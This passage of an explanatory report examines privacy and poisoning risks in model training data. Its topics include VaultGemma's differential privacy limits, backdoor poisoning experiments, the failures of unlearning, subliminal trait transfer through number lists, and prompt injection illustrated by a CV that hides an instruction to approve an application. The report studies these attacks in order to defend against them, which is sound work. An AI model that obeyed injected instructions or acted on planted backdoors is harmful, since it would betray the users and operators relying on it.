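VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens individually. Its developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may contain part of a medical report or several unrelated web pages, and one person's address could appear in hundreds of sequences.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. This works well for public knowledge, but training treats a home address copied across many websites the same way it treats the capital of France. For data that clearly belong to particular users, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as a unit.

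Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If a secret is in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). The engineers sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a passage with seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee hardly protects it.

### Memorization tests and scores

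Sinha and colleagues ran the 50-token test described earlier on about 1 million excerpts from the training data. VaultGemma produced no exact matches and no near matches (text that differs from the original by up to 10%), while every ordinary Gemma model produced some.

Finding no matches in a million attempts is consistent with a true match rate of about three in a million. The test also detects only nearly word-for-word copying, and a model that has learned less can reproduce less of its training data. The result therefore supports the guarantee, but on its own it would be weaker evidence of privacy.

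Training VaultGemma to limit the influence of any one record lowered its scores on standard tests. The scores in the table come from the technical report, and Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, lists the same scores for VaultGemma.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC-c) | 25% | 26.5% | 39.8% | 38.3% |
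| Easier science questions (ARC-e) | 25% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 25% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 50% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33% | 46.2% | not given | 49.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| Trivia without answer options (TriviaQA) | about 0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |

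Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and scores higher than VaultGemma on three of the six tests for which both have scores. However, GPT-2's score on the harder science questions is odd because it is higher than Gemma 3's. The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in trivia, which depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents.

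Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Software then checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data but with twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the real articles were newer than its training data. The software's checks are imperfect, but VaultGemma also scored below every ordinary Gemma model on the other two sets of topics.

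Besides leaving facts unlearned, private training may make false statements more likely, because in related fine-tuning tests Ramesh and colleagues found that it spread probability over more possible next tokens. When they trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. This ε threshold does not apply to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at an ε of 2 with far more data and much larger batches.

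### Whether the guarantee stops poisoning

If one record can barely change a model, one poisoned record can barely change it either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that differential privacy limits poisoning in this way, but that the protection fades as the number of poisoned records grows. The full bound for k records is

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

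Suppose training on clean data had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with some harmful behaviour. The table shows how far poisoned sequences could raise that chance without violating VaultGemma's guarantee.

| Poisoned sequences (k) | e^(2k) | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 100% |
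| 250 | about 10²¹⁷ | 100% |

For 13 or more sequences, the δ term alone is greater than 1, so the guarantee allows even behaviour that clean training would never produce. The backdoor experiment described earlier used 250 documents, which at their average length would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. Even for 250 sequences, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. Protecting against 250 sequences as strongly as VaultGemma protects against one would require an ε of about 0.008.

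Because the bound is above 100%, the guarantee rules out no outcome at that size. The attack could still fail, but Google's published tests of VaultGemma did not include poisoning.

Experiments suggest that private training can stop more poison than the proof covers. *Amulet* (2025) reports fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. Some of the texts carried a backdoor meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

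| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records and an ε of 8, the backdoor almost never worked, even though the factor in the bound is e⁵³⁶. A plausible reason is that the cap and the noise drown out a few unusual gradients, while thousands that point the same way still add up. Accuracy on clean texts fell from about 96% to 94% at an ε of 8, and to between 88% and 90% at an ε of 1.

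This was fine-tuning on a simple task, so it doesn't establish how many poisoned documents VaultGemma could withstand. An attacker who knows about the defence can also adapt to it. Jagielski and colleagues designed poison that the cap hardly weakens, and their attacks revealed about ten times as much influence, measured by ε, as earlier methods had. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier studies that reached different conclusions about backdoors. A newer proof in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers changes to both the training data and the later input, but the researchers tested it only on small image classifiers.

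Attackers can also poison training data to make a model leak someone else's records. Differential privacy still limits what can leak about each record, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one, as *Truth Serum* (2022) points out. But it does not stop the leak entirely. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues found that private training stopped a poisoned model from writing out a secret, but they could still identify the secret by comparing the model's loss on many guesses.

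### Removing duplicates and filtering output

Removing duplicates takes much less computation than private training, and it reduces copying considerably. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They also generated a million samples from each of two models with 1.5 billion weights. The model trained on data without long exact duplicates produced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other. *Merlin* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a roughly tenfold reduction.

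Membership inference was harder to prevent. Removing duplicates weakened two of the three tests that Kandpal and colleagues tried, but hardly affected the one that compares the model with another language model. Deduplication also leaves in any secret that appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records from the training data.

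Near-duplicates are also a problem because common deduplication methods remove only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on ten copies of 100-token passages and measured memorization with a membership test, in which guessing scores 0.5. Exact copies scored 0.90, copies with four tokens changed scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. An attacker can also easily avoid exact matching by wording each poisoned document differently.

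Private training works well with deduplication because it protects passages that appear once, and deduplication leaves fewer passages that appear many times.

A simple output filter can block exact copies without retraining. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one that blocked every exact match with the training data. They could still extract memorized information in slightly altered form by asking for a different style, and sometimes without changing the prompt. Such a filter also does not prevent poisoning, since a planted behaviour need not copy any training text.

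Developers can also leave some tokens out of the loss. For *Apertus* (2025), its developers left out about 2% of tokens, chosen according to the 50 tokens before each one. Exact copies of a passage therefore leave out the same tokens every time, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. This suppressed word-for-word copying in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights without lowering their test scores. The method offers no mathematical guarantee, and the model still learns the other 98% of tokens.

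### Private fine-tuning and private image generators

Some work since VaultGemma applies differential privacy after pretraining. VaultGemma's developers do this in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies differential privacy to preference training. Private fine-tuning needs far less computation than private pretraining. It protects the records that a hospital or company adds in fine-tuning, but not anything the model memorized in pretraining.

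*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee if it does not use the protected data again. A company can therefore fine-tune VaultGemma on its own records without weakening the protection of the model's pretraining data, but those records have no such protection unless the fine-tuning is also differentially private.

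Private training could be simpler for GANs because only the discriminator trains on real examples. A developer needs to cap gradients and add noise only when updating the discriminator, and this also protects the generator. A diffusion model needs the noise in updates to the whole network, because all of it trains on real images.

In the experiments described earlier, the noise added in private training caused a diffusion model to fail on small images and made a GAN's pictures very poor. Better results are possible, and McKenna and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on private diffusion models whose title describes the synthetic images as useful. They also expect their findings about noise, batch size and the amount of data to hold outside language. A hospital with 1,000 scans can't put more than 1,000 different scans in a batch, so it can't average out the noise nearly as well as Google could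 with half a million sequences.

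## How the exposure compares with that of ordinary software

Official bodies treat AI security as a separate case from that of ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, describes dangers "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems" and attributes them to AI's dependence on data. This is right about some of the weaknesses described so far, because large neural networks are harder to inspect and repair than programs and store some of their training data. But ordinary programs also have security holes and include work by people their users have never met. Strangers could influence software long before generative AI, which has mainly made it easier.

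### What an audit of a dataset can find

Programmers can read a program's source code, and version-control software records who changed each line and when. A reviewer can read only what changed since the last version. Reviewers still miss a great deal, but they can examine any part that looks suspicious. Web datasets are too large to read in full, so auditors rely on samples and automatic searches.

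*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion captioned web images. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the images (12.8 million), used software to read text in them and flag possible personal information, and checked flagged items by hand. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés.

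The manual check was necessary because the software often mistook random strings of characters for identity or account numbers. It also missed personal information that didn't fit a known pattern, and the audit of text concentrated on English. CommonPool's compilers had also relied on software to blur people's faces. In their test, the face detector found 90.5% of faces, a rate that would miss about 95 million in every billion. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

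A random sample is good for measuring common problems but poor for finding rare ones. If someone had planted 250 poisoned items among the 12.8 billion, the chance that a 0.1% sample contained any of them would be

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

The auditors would then still have to recognise the poisoned item among 12.8 million others.

Automatic searches can cover more, but someone must first specify what to look for. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which had been public for more than a year. Most American institutions cannot legally view such images. Researchers therefore compare fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm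 from AI. This method cannot find abuse images that nobody has identified before.

LAION withdrew its datasets, according to Fortune (2023). The full report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), also covers models that have already trained on such data. It is less clear how many of the images each model trained on. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

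Passwords are easier to search for. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 Common Crawl, which contains 2.67 billion pages. The scanner looked for text in the format of a password or access key, then checked whether the service it belonged to still accepted it. It found 11,908 working ones on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the total. One key appeared 57,029 times, which makes a model more likely to memorize it. Despite the title, Leon scanned the public archive, not DeepSeek's training set, and DeepSeek's filters may have removed many of these pages.

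This scan could cover the whole archive because a working key has a recognisable format and there is a definite test for it, whereas a poisoned document may have no recognisable format and there may be no definite test for it.

Generative models differ from ordinary software more in the finished product than in what goes into it. A compiled program consists of instructions with defined meanings, so a skilled analyst can work out what it does, although this can take months. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in this way. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in weights the way they often can in open-source software. The backdoor scanners described earlier look for signs of a planted behaviour but can miss it.

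### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

Even someone who could read a whole dataset might not find the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before fine-tuning and in more than 60% afterwards.

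The method also passed on harmful behaviour in a second test, where the model that wrote the numbers had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the copy trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of harmless questions. A copy trained on numbers from an ordinary model did so less than 1% of the time.

Both models started from the same weights, which explains how the numbers could carry the trait. Call the first model the teacher and the copy the student. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to a small change in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η × JᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The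 overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

η × Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so whatever the training examples are about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for small changes. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

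This makes it less useful to an attacker. A company that trains a model from scratch starts from random weights that no outsider has, so number lists on a web page could not pass a trait to the model in this way. The danger is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model, which is common. Checking that text for suspicious content, even line by line, would not be enough.

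Ordinary software has a partial counterpart, which Ken Thompson described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and a doctored one could add a backdoor to other programs, and to new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in anyone's source code. Programmers later developed a test in which they build the compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, use the result to build that source code again, and compare the outcome with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Repeating a model's training would not expose a hidden trait, because the trait is in the data and the second model would learn it too.

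### Removing the influence of a bad record

A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, test the program and send out an update, sometimes within hours. But deleting a poisoned document from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, allows for this by requiring developers to provide security patches "where possible" and advising them to test a major update as if it were a new model.

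The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the document. For Beam, this would take 6,144 processors almost four weeks, or about 4 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, it would cost about $8 million. The developer would then have to repeat the post-training.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 20 parts, removing one record means retraining one model, about 5% of the work. This suits someone who wants their own record deleted. But 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would almost certainly reach all 20 parts, so every model would need retraining. The chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million.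 Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

Most recent research looks for an approximation. A typical method trains the finished model a little further, raising its loss on the unwanted text while keeping its loss on other text low. Results on removing poison have been discouraging so far. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed against several kinds of poison, even with a generous computing budget.

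Rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which many companies do so that the model needs less memory, can also bring back unlearned facts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models which had apparently unlearned some text retained 21% of the knowledge on average, but 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning often changes each weight very little, so rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5 at the nearest tenth.

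Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on the others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

More thorough unlearning is possible, but it takes most of the computation needed for retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues made a model unlearn certain knowledge, then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained it to imitate the unlearned model. The copy resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as a model trained from scratch on clean data, and took 60 to 80% of the computation. The models were small, and the method requires the developer to know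 what to remove, which is often the hardest part of dealing with a backdoor.

Like any software company, an operator can still return to an earlier version. This works if the earlier version never trained on the poisoned documents. But if those documents have been on the web for years, several generations of models may have trained on them.

### Training data inside the product

A compiled program does not normally contain the data its developers used to test it. A company may include a customer database in a release by mistake, but it can leave the database out of the next release and the program will work as before. Developers cannot simply leave out a model's training data, because the model's weights are derived from it.

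Some memorization may be necessary for accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman and others on tasks in which a model must memorize some examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. If a rare kind of example appears only once in the training data, the model has no general pattern to learn from and can answer correctly about similar cases only by memorizing that example. Better engineering alone may therefore not remove all memorization.

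Ordinary software also leaks secrets on a large scale. Programmers had written the passwords that Leon found into the code of web pages, where any visitor could read them. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, a service that sends marketing emails, and one page contained 17 working keys for Slack, a workplace chat service. The models did not cause these leaks, but training on the pages could prolong them, because a model may retain a password after the owner has deleted the page. Leon's company helped the services cancel several thousand of the keys.

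People whose personal information is in a dataset have no such remedy. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team replied that the website showing the pictures was responsible, since LAION only listed the pictures' web addresses. If the website removes a picture, people who download the dataset later won't get it, but copies downloaded earlier and the models trained on them remain.

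Leaks through published results are also older than generative AI. Researchers first used membership inference on summary statistics about people's genes, and the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census after studying how much of its data outsiders could reconstruct from published figures. Language models are new in that they can reproduce whole pages of their training data, because they are built to write text like it.

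### Instructions and data in the same stream

Prompt injection attacks a finished model and needs no access to the training data. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack exposes another difference between language models and ordinary programs.

Many security professionals compare this exposure to SQL injection, an attack on websites. SQL is a language for sending commands to a database. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends a fixed command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as data.

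In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have such a remedy. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no built-in rule that the CV is only data.

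Developers can mark which text is data, train the model to prioritise the real instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but they all rely on the model keeping instructions separate from data, which its design does not enforce. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations not to use one where they couldn't tolerate the remaining risk.

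This argument rests on how the models work and does not prove that no solution exists. It also applies only to the model, not to the software around it. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger. The applicant's hidden sentence might then still change the score, but it could not make the system send out other people's applications.

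The same limits would help against backdoors with a rare trigger, which the attacker also has to place in text the agent reads. In their review of agents, Zhang and colleagues trace prompt injection to the decision to connect models to outside data and tools. They argue that defences designed for isolated models do not transfer well to connected ones.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Such attacks are now rare because a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. David C fears that attacks on language models will rise in the same way as companies add the models to most of their software, and that there will be no equally complete remedy.

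### Strangers in ordinary software

A well-known attack shows how much ordinary software depends on trust. In 2020, intruders at the American company SolarWinds hid malicious code in updates to its network-management program, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so checking it did not expose the malicious code. The hashes on Wikipedia's dumps have the same weakness, because they cannot reveal malicious text that was already present when the dump was made.

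The other attack targeted XZ Utils, a free compression program that is part of most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of its volunteer maintainer and then, in early 2024, added a backdoor. Part of it was in files that looked like test data. The code that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

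Public source code did not prevent this, but it helped with the repair. After Freund raised the alarm, other programmers found the malicious files, worked out much of what they did, and returned to an earlier version within days. A developer who noticed something equally odd in a language model would have no comparable files to inspect for the cause.

Poisoning training data can also take less effort than attacking ordinary software. Jia Tan needed years of useful work to get one person's approval, while web crawlers collect pages without anyone's approval. Some public code libraries, however, let anyone publish a package, and attackers regularly use them to spread malicious code. AI developers face both kinds of attack, because their systems also run on ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI inherits many of the weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain and adds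 new ones, such as dependence on outside data and models.

### Older systems that learn from data

Attackers manipulated data-driven systems long before generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues trace research on poisoning to attacks in 2006 on software that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. Bloggers manipulated Google's search results in a similar way in 2003, when they made a biography of George W. Bush the top result for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words. Google largely stopped this in 2007 by changing its ranking software.

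Some of these systems were much easier to repair. A simple spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail. If an attacker sends it 1,000 misleading messages, the operator can subtract their words from the counts and get exactly the filter that would have existed without them. Unlearning is harder in large neural networks because each training step depends on the weights left by the previous one.

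*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other changes since the older systems: datasets have become too large to check, and large networks can memorize odd examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. The second change explains why ordinary tests often failed to reveal a backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

| Question | Ordinary software | Older machine learning | Large generative models | Difference from software |
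|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can strangers influence the product? | Yes, usually with someone's approval | Yes, through emails, links or reports | Yes, often just by publishing a page | Degree |
| Can people check everything that goes in? | In principle, though they often don't | Often, if the dataset is small | No | Degree |
| Can an expert read the finished product? | Yes, with effort | Yes, for simple models | Only small parts | Kind, shared with other large neural networks |
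| Can the maker remove one bad contribution? | Yes, with a patch | Sometimes exactly, by subtraction | Only by costly retraining | Kind, shared with other large neural networks |
| Does the product reveal the data used to make it? | Only by mistake | Yes, usually indirectly | Yes, sometimes word for word | Kind, shared with most machine learning |
| Can it keep instructions apart from data? | Yes | Mostly irrelevant, as it takes no instructions | Not inside a language model | Kind, specific to models that follow instructions |

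Differences of degree can still be serious. In the second row, for example, a person can check 1,000 files but not 97 billion documents, and adding staff would not remove that practical limit.

### Where official guidance draws the line

The central difference is that a model's rules for making decisions come from its data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can change those rules, as the NSA and its partner agencies note in their guidance. The agencies call filtering malicious data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method. They suggest that companies ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate would cover little, because it excludes any poisoned data that nobody has found.

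In May 2025, the agencies recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that more clean data made almost no difference to a backdoor with a rare trigger. The agencies also suggested that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a slow decline is more likely to come from ordinary changes in its input. This could help with systems that keep learning while in use, but a backdoor from pretraining would cause no change until someone used the trigger.

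NIST distinguishes between attacks that exploit how models learn and attacks on the computers that run them, and leaves the second kind to existing security guides. Vassilev and colleagues compare machine learning with modern cryptography, where researchers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. The learning algorithms in common use have no such proofs, so most defences have only been shown to work in tests. Differential privacy is an exception because it provably limits leaks, but few developers accept its drawbacks. NIST's advice, similar to David C's, is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

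ETSI names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. But any software company would recognise most of its 13 principles, such as controlling access, keeping an inventory, testing before release and logging what the system does. Its most specific rule on training data is that developers must document where they got public data, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". ETSI recommends recording at least the address of each page and the time of collection.

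Such records would let a developer quickly check whether a reported page was in the training data, though they would not prevent an attack. They would work roughly like version control for software, except that they would identify the source of a problem without providing a way to remove it.

### How often such attacks happen

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice and list only a few real cases. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after release because users had got it to post offensive messages. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In a third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of a malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that identifies such programs, so that it would misclassify them.

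All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so attackers could see whether their attacks were working and try again. None was a large model trained on a fixed copy of the web. Someone who poisons pretraining data may have to wait a year or more for the model and may never find out whether the attack worked. Attackers who use prompt injection find out within seconds, which probably helps explain why David C says it is regularly reported.

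Surveys suggest that poisoning is much more common than NIST's short list implies. The British compliance company IO surveyed about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States for its *State of Information Security Report* (2025), and 26% said that data poisoning had affected their organisation in the past year. Some of the gap may be due to companies keeping attacks secret, but few of those surveyed are likely to train large models, and respondents may have counted any bad data that reached an AI tool. A survey also cannot establish whether anyone confirmed an attack.

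The true rate of attacks on training data is unknown, and the public record probably understates it. A company knows something has happened when its website goes down or its files are locked, but it may not notice that its model has a backdoor. If it does suspect one, it has little reason to say so publicly. There is firmer evidence that illegal and private material has got into training data without any attack. Outside researchers who audited LAION-5B, Common Crawl and CommonPool reported such material in each, after the data was already public.
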